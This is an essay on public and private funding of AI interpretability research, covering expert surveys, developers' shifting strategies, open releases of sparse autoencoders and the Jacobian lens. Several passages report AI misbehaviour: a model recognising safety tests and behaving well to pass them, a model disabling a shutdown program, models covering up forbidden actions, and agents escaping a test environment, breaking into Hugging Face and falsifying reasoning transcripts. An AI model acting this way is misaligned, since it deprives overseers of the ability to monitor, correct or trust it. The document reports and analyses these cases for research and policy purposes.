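One version of this worry is that researchers study models that are too weak. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) started with the 411 works cited in a recent survey of interpretability. They removed works from before 2019, works without experiments on a model, and works that used only closed models, custom models or designs other than the transformer (the standard design for language models). This left 184 papers.

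For each paper, they found the largest model studied and looked up its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge on which random guessing scores 25 per cent. When a model had no score, mostly because it was an older design, they used the score of the model closest in size. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6 per cent studied only models scoring below 40 per cent, although much better open-weight models were available by then.

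The gap in size also grew. In 2019–2020, the median open-weight model released was 2.7 times as large as the median model in the research papers. By 2024, it was 10.3 times as large.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues think part of the explanation is that large models are difficult to run. A well-equipped university group can study a model with 70 billion weights, but a model with 530 billion needs about a terabyte of GPU memory just to run, so researchers have to spread it over several machines and rewrite the experiment to suit.

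There are three reasons to be careful with these figures. The papers an expert survey cites are not a random sample, and they probably include many influential older studies. The ratio of sizes can grow when companies release bigger models, even if researchers change nothing. The paper also introduces NDIF, a shared service that runs large models for researchers, so its authors have an interest in showing that the service is needed. These problems don't make the 60.6 per cent wrong, but the figure doesn't show how much of the gap comes from a lack of computing and how much from researchers' choices.

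Models that score above 40 per cent on MMLU have also become easier to run. Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues use in their examples, scores above 60 per cent and runs on a single good graphics card. Researchers with small budgets no longer have to study models that are barely better than guessing.

Small models are still common, however. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, from May 2026, criticizes the use of small models and simplified tasks. For instance, many studies look at how a model predicts a single next word, while real users ask for answers hundreds of words long. More computing power alone would not solve the problem of simplified tasks, because researchers choose them partly to keep experiments under control.

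Delaney, Guest and Williams suggest that universities may be particularly well suited to interpretability research because improving the techniques doesn't require the largest models. But Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say that many interesting abilities appear only in large models.

Both can be right, because they concern different research outputs. A researcher can invent a better way to train a sparse autoencoder on a small model, and others can then try it on a large one. But researchers can't learn how a model plans a complicated deception by studying one that is unable to do so. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* takes the middle position that simple settings are valuable for controlled tests, but the results may not carry over. So the case for giving outsiders access to large models is strongest when they are studying advanced behaviour or checking whether a method still works at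 full scale.

### What experts would do with $10 million

Paper counts cannot show whether extra research would be useful, so another approach is to ask experts. For *Expert Survey*, a team led by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, divided AI reliability and security into 105 research areas. The team invited 515 researchers to rate these areas between December 2024 and March 2025, and 53 did. About half were academics, and most of the rest worked in industry or for nonprofits.

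Respondents chose the subjects they knew and rated their agreement with two statements about each area, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The importance statement was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The tractability statement was that an additional $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress. The team multiplied the two average ratings to get a score out of 25, and ranked the 76 areas that had at least three ratings on both statements.

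Forecasting new abilities as models grow ranked first with 21.25, and tests for dangerous capabilities took several of the next places. Areas concerned with interpretability ranked from 12th to 60th. The number of ratings is in brackets.

| Rank | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | How language models reason, and the limits of their reasoning | 5.00 (3) | 3.50 (4) | 17.50 |
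| 13 | Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 (8) | 4.00 (7) | 17.50 |
| 27 | Changing training to make models easier to interpret | 4.00 (5) | 3.80 (5) | 15.20 |
| 50 | Developmental interpretability | 3.75 (8) | 3.29 (7) | 12.32 |
| 55 | Interpretability foundations | 3.38 (8) | 3.43 (7) | 11.57 |
| 60 | Feature and circuit analysis | 3.43 (7) | 3.17 (6) | 10.86 |

Feature and circuit analysis, near the bottom, includes sparse autoencoders. "Foundations" covers basic questions about how models represent concepts. Validation, near the top, means checking whether interpretability methods can be trusted and whether they still work when someone uses them to change a model. So these experts saw more value in testing and using the tools than in making more of them.

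They also agreed about validation much more than about the rest. Validation had one of the five lowest levels of disagreement in the whole survey, while feature and circuit analysis had the second highest. Some respondents evidently thought finding features and circuits was very important, and others thought it hardly mattered.

Individual rankings mean little because so few people answered. Only three people rated the importance of research on how models reason, and all of them gave it 5. If one of them had given it 3, its rank would have fallen from 12th to 27th. The difference in importance between validation and feature analysis is 0.95 points, with a standard error of about 0.7 by a rough calculation, so it could be due to chance. The team describe their results as directional and ask readers to treat them as one piece of evidence among many.

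Respondents may also favour their own field. They know its problems best, they probably chose it because they thought it mattered, and some would benefit from a grant. The team made this more likely by starting its recruitment with each paper's first author, among the papers it had picked as examples of each area. Since the answers were anonymous, the team could not check how much this affected the results.

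This bias makes it risky to compare interpretability with fields such as cybersecurity, because different people rated each. Comparisons within interpretability are safer, since many of the same people probably rated several of its areas. If interpretability researchers do favour their field, the middling scores they gave two of its central activities are even more striking.

The grant in the question, $10 million over two years, is modest by government standards and much less than the $150 million Goodfire raised in a single round. The team suggest that important areas with low tractability scores, including research on how models reason, may need larger programmes lasting several years. A low tractability score could therefore be an argument for more public money rather than less.

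But respondents did not have to say whether a developer would do the same work without a grant, so the survey is evidence about where research would be useful, not about whether public funding would lead to extra research. The survey also predates most of the recent growth in philanthropic spending on AI safety, so the next $10 million may achieve less now than it would have in early 2025.

### Why validation may fall between companies and universities

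If validation is as useful as the experts think, why do the usual sources of research not supply more of it?

Companies have the best models to test methods on and a practical reason to find out which methods work. Sharkey and colleagues credit industry with significant advances in interpretability, but warn that companies have a lot of influence over the field. Companies publish more selectively than universities, often have financial conflicts of interest and may disclose less about what they did. A developer that finds a method useless can move on without publishing the result, so others may waste time trying the same method.

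Universities have more reason to publish, but not necessarily this kind of work. According to *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, whose authors are mostly academics, a paper can be accepted for a new method without showing that the method is useful. Reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as "merely engineering". In most of machine learning, a new method has to beat existing ones on a standard test, but interpretability has no agreed tests like this. Researchers often compare their methods only with other interpretability methods, even though rewording the instructions to the model might work better.

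As evidence, the paper cites a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, where 21.8 per cent of submissions had at least one reviewer who described them as insufficiently actionable. One critical reviewer was enough for a paper to count, which raises the figure. But people who submit to a workshop on practical uses presumably think their work has some, so the share in the field as a whole could be even higher.

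These incentives fit the prediction from economic theory that checking published results is among the work companies are least likely to do. They also add to the worry that grant reviewers from the same field might choose more new methods when testing existing ones is the greater need.

Some researchers already do this work, so the gap is only partial. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* describes two recent benchmarks, AxBench and MIB, that compare methods systematically. In AxBench, prompting and further training often steered a model's behaviour better than interpretability methods did. A funder would want findings like this before paying for more of the same tools.

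David Bau argues for research driven by curiosity rather than practical value, because nobody can yet tell which techniques will turn out to be useful. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* accepts that exploratory work is necessary and recommends only that the field keep track of what its findings make possible. The expert survey's question about measurable progress within two years puts exploratory research at a disadvantage, so a low score for interpretability foundations may mean that the research is unpromising, or only that it is slow.

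## What developers fund and the reasons they give

Developers also choose between exploratory and practical research, but with their own money. Since late 2025, the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have moved towards practical work and published their reasons. Governments might have good reason to take over long-term research if developers gave it up because it pays too slowly, but the money might do more good elsewhere if they gave it up because it wasn't working.

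### Amodei's appeal to rival companies

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the case for interpretability in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wanted a "brain scan" for AI models, a check-up that would probably find a wide range of problems, such as a tendency to lie or seek power. He expected this within five to ten years but feared that extremely powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

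Most of the essay is about safety, but Amodei also gave a commercial reason for interpretability research. Businesses keep AI out of some financial and safety-critical work because they cannot put limits on its mistakes. In mortgage lending, the law requires explainable decisions, which rules out a model that nobody understands. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a "unique advantage" in industries that value explanations. He added that competitors who didn't like that idea should invest more in interpretability themselves, and he named Google DeepMind and OpenAI as companies that should do so.

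If Amodei was right about the market, Anthropic resembles company A in the earlier example, which gains enough from a project to pay for all of it. But Anthropic would keep its advantage only while rivals lacked it, so it also has a reason to keep some results secret. His appeal to competitors also implies that he thought the industry was spending too little.

Amodei thought interpretability suited academics and independent researchers because it resembles basic science and much of it needs little computing power. He wanted many more of them to work on it, but did not say who should pay them. He also complained of resistance within universities, citing reports that a leading machine-learning conference had rejected a popular interpretability workshop on what seemed a pretext.

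In his essay, Amodei asked governments for a law requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He opposed making such tests compulsory for now because nobody yet knew what the law should require. He also supported restrictions on chip exports to China, which he thought could give democracies a lead of a year or two and therefore some time to spend on interpretability. He did not ask for research grants, though this doesn't mean he opposed public funding.

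### Google DeepMind's change of direction

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it no longer aimed to reverse-engineer whole models. The team now starts with a problem that matters for safety, finds a task on today's models that resembles it, and judges methods by how well they do on that task.

Their main example comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for bad behaviour before release, the rate unexpectedly fell to zero. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. The researchers looked for the direction in the model's activations that represented "this is a test". The method that worked best needed only two contrasting prompts. The researchers took the difference between the activations the prompts produced as the direction, and subtracted it while the model took the safety tests.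 The rate of bad behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. This partly repaired a test that Anthropic needed, though the researchers did not understand most of what the model was doing.

Smith and colleagues said they changed course partly because recent models do things worth studying that older ones did not, such as recognising when they are being tested. They said most existing techniques work poorly on this behaviour because it involves large models and long chains of reasoning. They were also disappointed with the results of more ambitious research, both their own and other people's. They had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, then cut back because these did not seem useful enough to justify the field's investment in them.

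The team also wanted to choose problems where it could contribute more than other safety researchers. Its members know how to alter a model's internals and have experience in explaining strange behaviour when nobody knows the right answer. But some of a company team's advantage comes from its employer. Smith and colleagues attribute part of the success of Lindsey's group at Anthropic to early access to new models and to private records of their training. The Google DeepMind team, which had similar access, searched training records for Gemini 3 Pro and found some signs that the model suspected it was being tested, along with odd remarks such as "My trust in reality is fading". University researchers would have needed Google's cooperation to do this.

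Some of the team's work no longer involves looking inside models. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems when it received notice that it would be shut down before it could finish. It sometimes disabled the shutdown program, and its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction mattered more. When the researchers told it that shutdown came first, it always complied. This method took little effort and gave a convincing answer, but such work makes staff counts harder to interpret, since a person on an interpretability team may spend months on similar experiments.

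The change also affects the case for public money. In the expert survey, checking whether interpretability methods work ranked far above finding more features and circuits. Google DeepMind is now paying for some of that checking itself, by testing complicated methods against simple ones on practical tasks.

### Anthropic's shorter horizon

Anthropic's team described a similar change on 3 December 2026. According to Lindsey, the team's main aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them into parts and explaining how the parts work together. Over the previous year, the team had moved towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

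One reason developers give for funding interpretability research is that models may increasingly reason without writing their thoughts down. Developers usually monitor a model by reading its answers and written reasoning, which works only if the important steps appear there. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this trend continues, developers will need to inspect models' activations as well.

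Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) shares this concern. Its *Technical primer* (2026), an introduction to monitoring, warns that some of the most useful techniques could become less effective as AI develops. Developers have a strong motive of their own to find replacements, because they use their models to write their code and run their systems. Monitoring is therefore one of the kinds of interpretability research least likely to need a subsidy.

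Another reason is the growing number of investigations into model misbehaviour. Besides the cyber exploits against real systems, Lindsey mentions models that tried to cover up forbidden actions. One investigation concerned an incident during cyber testing involving the AI Security Institute. Anthropic wants to find out what caused such incidents, explain them clearly to the public, and predict how changes in training will affect a model's behaviour.

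The change was partly a response to results. Lindsey writes that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic's team page describes one such method, the natural language autoencoder, which trains Claude to turn its own activations into readable sentences. Anthropic is beginning to base monitors it runs in production on tools of this type, so it already has a practical use for the research it funds.

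The team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary safeguard. A readable sentence is easier to use than a list of features, but it can still be wrong, and the reader may have no other way to check the model's reasoning. Anthropic has about a year left to reach Amodei's 2027 goal.

Anthropic still does basic research. Lindsey's update includes work on how models think and how they apply what they learned in training to new situations. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, August 2026) returns to the old goal of reading a network's weights as if they were a computer program. One obstacle is that models store more concepts than they have activations, so unrelated features can end up strongly connected, and someone reading the weights would think these connections had a purpose.

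Turner and colleagues studied the problem by training a model with a single layer. They scored each connection on how much it changed the model's output and whether the change was helpful. Commercial models have many layers, so this work is far from use in any product. It is direct evidence that a developer will sometimes pay for basic research, and that researchers still have to solve elementary problems in very small models.

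Anthropic also supports smaller projects through a fellowship programme. The company's October 2026 *Circuits Updates* describes a project that improved the Jacobian lens, a tool for finding which concepts a model represents partway through its calculation. The original version averages measurements, including some very noisy ones, from many places in a text. The new version sorts the activations into groups and mostly ignores the groups that give poor readings. Kola Ayonrinde, who led the project, and Lindsey released the code, making this another method that Anthropic has given away.

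### OpenAI's mixed approach

OpenAI has funded both ambitious and practical interpretability research. Its November 2025 paper, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, describes language models trained so that most of their weights are zero. Each part of these models connects to only a few others, which makes it easier to trace how the models reach an answer. In its announcement, OpenAI described this as "a very ambitious bet" and acknowledged that mechanistic interpretability had so far been less immediately useful than other approaches.

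One of the researchers, Leo Gao, defended the goal of fully understanding neural networks in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argued that the field was finding simpler and more accurate descriptions of how models work, and that this kind of understanding makes it much easier to find what has gone wrong. This was his own opinion, not OpenAI's policy, but OpenAI was paying for this research at about the time Google DeepMind was moving away from it.

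OpenAI uses practical interpretability research as part of its security. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes a layered system for monitoring how the company's models behave internally. The bottom layer consists of activation probes, small programs trained to recognise a particular pattern in a model's activations. Probes add little computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway. In the other layers, AI models review and investigate suspicious behaviour, and human staff respond to what they find.

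Looking inside models seems to have played little part in the investigation of a serious incident a few months earlier. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. In a post on his personal blog, *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) examined the reports that followed. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning. The agents had looked for ways to falsify these transcripts, and METR found that they had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of those it checked.

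Henry searched OpenAI's 51-page report and then METR's 91-page report, and found the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" in neither. This doesn't prove that nobody looked at the model's activations, but METR wrote that it couldn't run the main model involved, and OpenAI told METR that OpenAI's researchers couldn't run it either.

A bigger research budget might not have prevented the breach. OpenAI said the system it now uses to monitor written reasoning would have raised the alarm more than a day earlier, but the system was not running at the time. The company had failed to use a method it already understood. More research could have helped afterwards, if investigators had been able to compare the agents' unreliable transcripts with their activations.

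OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, named Goodfire as one of four outside organisations that will study OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company. The organisations can publish their findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the programme fell short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's promise to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

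### Can companies sell interpretability?

Goodfire is the best test of whether interpretability can be a business. The $207 million it raised came from investors who expect a financial return, though some also have other reasons to be interested. Menlo Ventures led the $50 million round in April 2025, and Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* lists Anthropic among the other investors. Amodei's essay from the same month says Anthropic was investing in interpretability start-ups. Venture Capital Access Online's *AI Lab Goodfire Raises $150M at $1.25B Valuation* (2026), a press release, says B Capital led the next round and lists Salesforce Ventures, the investment arm of a large software company, among the new investors.

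Goodfire says it uses its tools for its own research and works alongside customers, who can also use them to monitor a model after release. This supports the idea that businesses will pay for interpretability. But investment in Goodfire is a poor measure of its sales, because investors may be paying for what the company might become or for the chance that a larger one will buy it.

OpenAI considered buying the interpretability startup Goodfire. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, from November 2026, reports that Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke to Goodfire several times during the summer, while staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches. The price would have been at least four times Goodfire's February valuation. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research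 that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* adds that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who used to work at OpenAI.

An offer on that scale would suggest that a developer can value interpretability very highly once it has a problem to solve. A purchase could also make the tools less widely available, because an independent Goodfire can sell to anyone, while OpenAI might keep the best tools for itself. The talks also complicate Goodfire's role as an assessor, since it is examining a company that considered buying it, and one of its investors, Anthropic, competes with OpenAI. OpenAI's rules for assessors cover conflicts of interest, but a publicly funded assessor could avoid these conflicts.

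Selling interpretability may also favour some uses over others. Amodei recommended treating it like a hidden exam for AI models and warned against training models directly on its results. If developers reward a model for activations that look safe, it may learn to produce them without becoming safer, and the exam stops being useful. Goodfire's customers, however, want better models as well as accurate diagnoses. A company can pursue both aims if it keeps some tests separate from training, but the customer has to be willing to pay for tests that do not improve the product.

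Even a well-funded company relies on resources that others provide for free. In September 2026, Ai2, a nonprofit research institute, described how Goodfire used Ai2's open models and training materials to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples, predict how the training would change a model, and test ways to fix the problem. Goodfire could do this because Ai2 publishes its training data and code as well as its model weights. Grants for open models can therefore also help private interpretability research.

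### What the companies don't publish

Amodei wrote that Anthropic was "doubling down" on interpretability, but gave no budget. A change in priorities also doesn't show how much long-term research a company has cut. Suppose a team of 20 spends 80 per cent of its time on long-term work, then grows to 60 people and reduces that share to 30 per cent. Its long-term work increases from the equivalent of 16 full-time people to 18. If the team had stayed at 20 people, the same shift would have cut its long-term work by more than half, and the company could have made the same announcement.

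Unpublished results are another problem. In the October *Circuits Updates*, Anthropic's researchers share minor findings they are unlikely to turn into a paper, and ask readers to treat them like remarks at a lab meeting. This helps, but other results may never leave the company, so a government could pay for an experiment that a developer has already tried.

Companies may also make public statements to attract staff, reassure customers or influence regulation, and a team has an interest in presenting a change of plan as wise. Statements are most credible when they make the company or its past work look worse, as Google DeepMind's account of its disappointing results with SAEs does.

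### Too slow to pay, or too hard to do?

The companies' statements partly support the view that private money is plentiful but favours quick results. Lindsey's first reason for the change was that Anthropic needs interpretability for safety work now. The new horizon of 6 to 18 months is shorter than most doctoral projects. OpenAI likewise described mechanistic research as less immediately useful. Amodei thought academics were well suited to the parts of interpretability that resemble basic science. If developers concentrate on their own urgent problems, public funders could pay for slower work that benefits everyone.

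But the companies also say that fully explaining a model has turned out to be hard. Smith and colleagues write that near-complete reverse-engineering still seems far out of reach. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) leave out part of a model's activity, and this error "shows no signs of going away". When researchers disable one part of a model, other parts can make up for the loss, which makes it hard to tell what the disabled part did. The team also advised more researchers, in universities as well as companies, to take the practical approach, which suggests that its concern with the ambitious work was not only that Google could not wait for results.

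A developer's decision to stop funding interpretability research doesn't show whether the research is still worth funding publicly. Suppose a full explanation of how models work would be worth 400 to the world, including 100 to the developer that paid for it, and an attempt costs 10. The expected benefit exceeds the cost for the developer only if the chance of success is above 10%, but for the world it does so above 2.5%. The developer would therefore stop if the chance were 5%, when public funding would be worthwhile, and also if it were 1%, when public funding would not be.

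| Chance of success | Expected gain to the developer | Expected benefit to everyone | Would the developer pay 10? | Is it worth 10 overall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15 | 60 | Yes | Yes |
| 5% | 5 | 20 | No | Yes |
| 1% | 1 | 4 | No | No |

With these invented numbers, a developer stops funding the research once it thinks the chance of success has fallen below 10 per cent, but the research is still worthwhile for society as long as the chance is at least 2.5 per cent. A public funder would need its own estimate to know whether the chance is between those two figures. Disappointing results lower that estimate, but they don't show by how much.

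Smith and colleagues call ambitious reverse-engineering "one bet among several". They say they can't rule out success with more time and money, and they do not want everyone to stop working on it. OpenAI's work on models with few connections and Anthropic's work on a single-layer model show that some developers still think parts of the problem are worth studying. This weakens both the claim that the work is hopeless and the claim that companies will leave all of it to governments.

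Basic research can also produce useful findings without fully explaining a network. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay published on a Stanford University website, lists several discoveries about how networks work that led to better designs, including improvements to image-recognition models. Companies will pay for better models, which weakens these examples as an argument for public funding.

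Funders have options besides seeking a perfect explanation of a model or a monitor that works next year. They could support basic research that does not require understanding every weight, such as studying how training changes a model's behaviour or whether a written translation of its activations is accurate. Anthropic is working on some of these questions, but its results may apply only to Claude. A funder could pay researchers to repeat the work on several open-weight models and publish the failures as well as the successes.

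Smith and colleagues prefer short projects partly because they think artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) might arrive within two to five years. A government that agrees would expect little from a ten-year programme, even a promising one. But Smith and colleagues say they would want frequent tests of progress even if such AI were 20 years away. They suggest judging ambitious research by whether its methods work on real tasks. A public funder could use that standard to decide which long-term projects to continue.

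## Open releases of sparse autoencoders and software: who reuses them?

Google DeepMind's interpretability team kept releasing sparse autoencoders after cutting back its own research on them, as it acknowledged in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*. Releases like this are spillovers that outsiders can observe, because anyone can download the files and publish what they do with them. They show that developers supply some public goods without a subsidy. It is harder to tell how much those goods are worth and what researchers would have done without them.

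### What Google DeepMind gave away

SAEs for language models began partly outside the big companies. MATS, a nonprofit programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, lists an early paper on them from 2023 among its projects. Developers then trained much larger sets. The high cost of training a full set limited what researchers outside industry could do (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, *Gemma Scope*, 2024), so the paper's team at Google DeepMind released SAEs for every layer of Google's open-weight Gemma 2 models with about 2 and 9 billion weights, and for some layers of the 27-billion version.

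The project produced more than 400 SAEs and used over a fifth of the computing that went into GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. A rough calculation suggests that a university could afford this. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations, and a fifth of that is 6 × 10²². A modern chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 42,000 hours, which would cost $125,000 at $3 an hour. Staff, storage and failed runs would add a lot, but a large research grant could cover the total.

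*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, December 2025) is much bigger. It covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models, which have between 270 million and 27 billion weights. The team trained SAEs at three points in each layer, in two sizes (about 16,000 and 256,000 features) and with two settings for how many features are active at once. The five models have 188 layers in total, so this part of the release should contain 188 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 2,256 SAEs. Each has a second version for the chat model, which brings the total to 4,512.

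The release also includes transcoders. An SAE describes the activations at one point in a model, while a transcoder uses a few active features to predict what one part of a layer will do to those activations. This helps researchers trace how one step in a calculation leads to the next. Anthropic had invented a version that spans several layers, called a cross-layer transcoder. The computation it needs rises with the square of the number of layers, and the Google team limited this with a variant of software by OpenAI's Leo Gao. The release therefore builds on work published by two of Google's competitors. Even with that software, the team trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models.

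McDougall and colleagues used the same kind of text that Google had used to train Gemma 3. Outsiders could not have copied this exactly, because Google does not publish its training text. For the chat versions, the team took users' prompts from two public collections and had the Gemma models write the replies. Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2* quotes the company as saying that the project stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over a trillion SAE weights. At a typical cloud price of 2 cents per gigabyte per month, storing that much data would cost $2.2 million a month.

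The licence, CC-BY-4.0, lets anyone use and adapt the files for any purpose, even commercially, if they credit the source. McDougall and colleagues write that the quality of outside research with the first set encouraged them to make a second, but they are not obliged to make a third.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) go out of date. SAEs made for Gemma 3 do not fit Gemma 4, which outsiders were already studying in 2026. A published method can last for decades, but somebody has to pay for new SAEs every time researchers move to a new model.

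### What other groups released

In 2024, OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4 but released SAEs only for GPT-2, an open-weight model from 2019. Later that year, a group led by researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai released Llama Scope, a set of 256 SAEs for Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 8B. A university group can therefore also supply this kind of public good, including for a company's model.

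Anthropic's circuit-tracing tools, released in May 2025, diagram the features that lead a model to its answer. Participants in the company's fellowship programme built them for open-weight models, including Google's Gemma 2 2B. A year later, Anthropic released natural language autoencoders for open-weight models. A commenter in instagraham's forum thread *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) listed versions for models from Alibaba, Google and Meta, the largest with 70 billion weights. Another commenter replied that Alibaba's Qwen team deserved credit for already releasing a sparse autoencoder toolkit for its own models.

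Almost all of these releases are for open-weight models, and outsiders could not use SAEs for closed models anyway. As a result, companies share their methods but keep private most of what they learn about their best models. If a closed model hides its reasoning in a way that open models do not, SAEs for Gemma will not reveal it.

### How the Jacobian lens changed hands

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, shows how a tool can pass between a developer, its competitor and a nonprofit. Anthropic introduced it in July 2026 in *A global workspace in language models* and an accompanying paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

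A model turns its activations into words only at the end of its calculation, so the activations in the middle are hard to read. The J-lens estimates which words they would tend to make the model say later. Suppose raising one activation by 0.01 raises the score of the word "spider" by 0.03 in one text, 0.02 in another and 0.01 in a third. The slopes are 3, 2 and 1, which average 2. If the activation is 1.5 in a new text, it adds 2 × 1.5 = 3 points to the score of "spider". The J-lens in effect does this for every activation and every word, then lists the words with the highest scores.

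In the paper's notation, the lens for layer ℓ is the matrix

J_ℓ = average of ∂(final activations) / ∂(activations at layer ℓ),

where the average covers a thousand texts and all the later positions in each text. To read a set of activations, researchers multiply them by this matrix and then apply the model's own last step, which turns final activations into a score for each word.

In an example from Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens*, Qwen is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, and it answers correctly without writing out any reasoning. Partway through the calculation, the top word in the lens is "spiders", which is in neither the question nor the answer. The lens finds only concepts that the model can express as a single item in its vocabulary, and its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise.

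Anthropic asked outsiders to comment on its global workspace paper before it came out. The collection of replies, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), includes one from Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda (2026) describes using an advance draft to repeat the work on Qwen3.6-27B with two MATS trainees, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia. The results held for foreign-language prompts and misspelled words but not for poetry or arithmetic, perhaps because of mistakes in the experiments or because Qwen is a weaker model.

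Nanda's group needed 25 texts instead of a thousand. On a model with 397 billion weights, they used four texts, and the job took eight graphics chips about an hour. That would cost about $32 at $4 per chip-hour. Nanda also wrote that he would like to use the J-lens to check Gemini, Google's closed model. If he does, Google, one of Anthropic's main competitors, will benefit from research that Anthropic paid for.

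The next improvement dealt with the early layers. A program calculates the slopes by working backwards from the end of the model, and errors build up on the way. *R-lens*, a forum post, presents a version that treats some quantities as constant during this step, which reduces the errors with almost no extra computation. For the text "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", "Japan" appears in the R-lens output at layer 2, but not in the J-lens output until layer 14. The R-lens had no advantage on the smallest models and its biggest advantage on the largest, DeepSeek-V4-Flash (284 billion weights).

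Blank and others in Nanda's MATS group probably wrote the R-lens post. Blank's Hugging Face account hosts the lenses for eight models under the title *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, and the lenses use the same settings as the group's earlier replication, with 25 texts and the first four positions left out.

The R-lens is based on layer-wise relevance propagation, which researchers in Berlin introduced in 2015 to explain the decisions of image-recognition systems. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) adapted it to language models in *AttnLRP*. They work at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute and the Technical University of Berlin. Both institutions receive public money, so public funding probably helped pay for some of the work behind the R-lens years before the J-lens existed.

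In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey combined both methods in the J++ lens, which came from Anthropic's fellowship programme. Anthropic reports that the lens finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier version. The project's demonstration runs on the same Qwen model that Nanda's group used.

| Step | Who did it | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight Qwen model | Alibaba | Alibaba |
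| Relevance propagation | Researchers in Berlin and elsewhere | Probably governments, at least in part |
| J-lens | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Replication on Qwen | Nanda, Blank and Bhatia | Probably MATS, with Google DeepMind employing Nanda |
| R-lens | Probably Blank and others in Nanda's group | Probably MATS |
| J++ lens | Ayonrinde and Lindsey | Anthropic |

MATS, which became a nonprofit in 2024 and supported about 90 trainees that summer, depends mainly on philanthropy. Companies and donors thus paid for most of this chain of work. Anthropic recovered part of its investment within three months, because outsiders improved its tool and it could use the improvement for free.

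This chain of reuse succeeded, but many releases probably lead nowhere, and some reuse produces negative results. *J-Lens*, a post about a failed replication on the small, old model GPT-2, reports that the new tool did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers. The logit lens is a simpler method that applies a model's last step directly to its middle layers. Using 150 texts instead of 30 made almost no difference. The R-lens results suggest that small models are a poor place to test such tools. Still, a failure like this is worth publishing, and the developer that invented the tool would have had little reason to look for it.

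### Who keeps the software working?

Most of this research depends on a few shared programs. Nanda wrote TransformerLens, which records and changes a model's activations, before he joined Google DeepMind. Other people now maintain it. The researcher Joseph Bloom started SAELens, a program for training and loading SAEs. In March 2024 he and Johnny Lin announced Neuronpedia, a website where people can look up features and try interpretability tools without installing anything. Philanthropic grants have helped pay for the site.

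A few people do much of the work of maintaining open interpretability software. In its post about the J-lens, Neuronpedia thanks David Chanin for keeping up with fixes to SAELens, Michael Hanna for maintaining the circuit-tracing software, and four other SAELens contributors, whom it lists only by username. Neuronpedia had lenses ready for 36 models within days of Anthropic's announcement and asked readers to contribute more.

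The big companies rely on this work too. On the Hugging Face page for *Gemma Scope 2*, Google tells users to load its SAEs with SAELens. Anthropic also refers users of *headvis*, its tool for displaying which earlier words a model draws on, to SAELens if they need SAEs. Anthropic warns that headvis is "not maintained and not accepting contributions", and *jacobian-lens*, the code for the J-lens, carries the same warning. Anyone may copy and change the J-lens code under its Apache 2.0 licence, but users will have to repair it themselves if it stops working.

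Economic theory would predict this gap, because repairing a tool brings less attention than inventing one and mostly benefits strangers who will never know who did the work. Filling the gap would also be cheap. Employing two engineers for a year at $250,000 each would cost $500,000, less than the single grant of $743,500 for Potts's research at Stanford.

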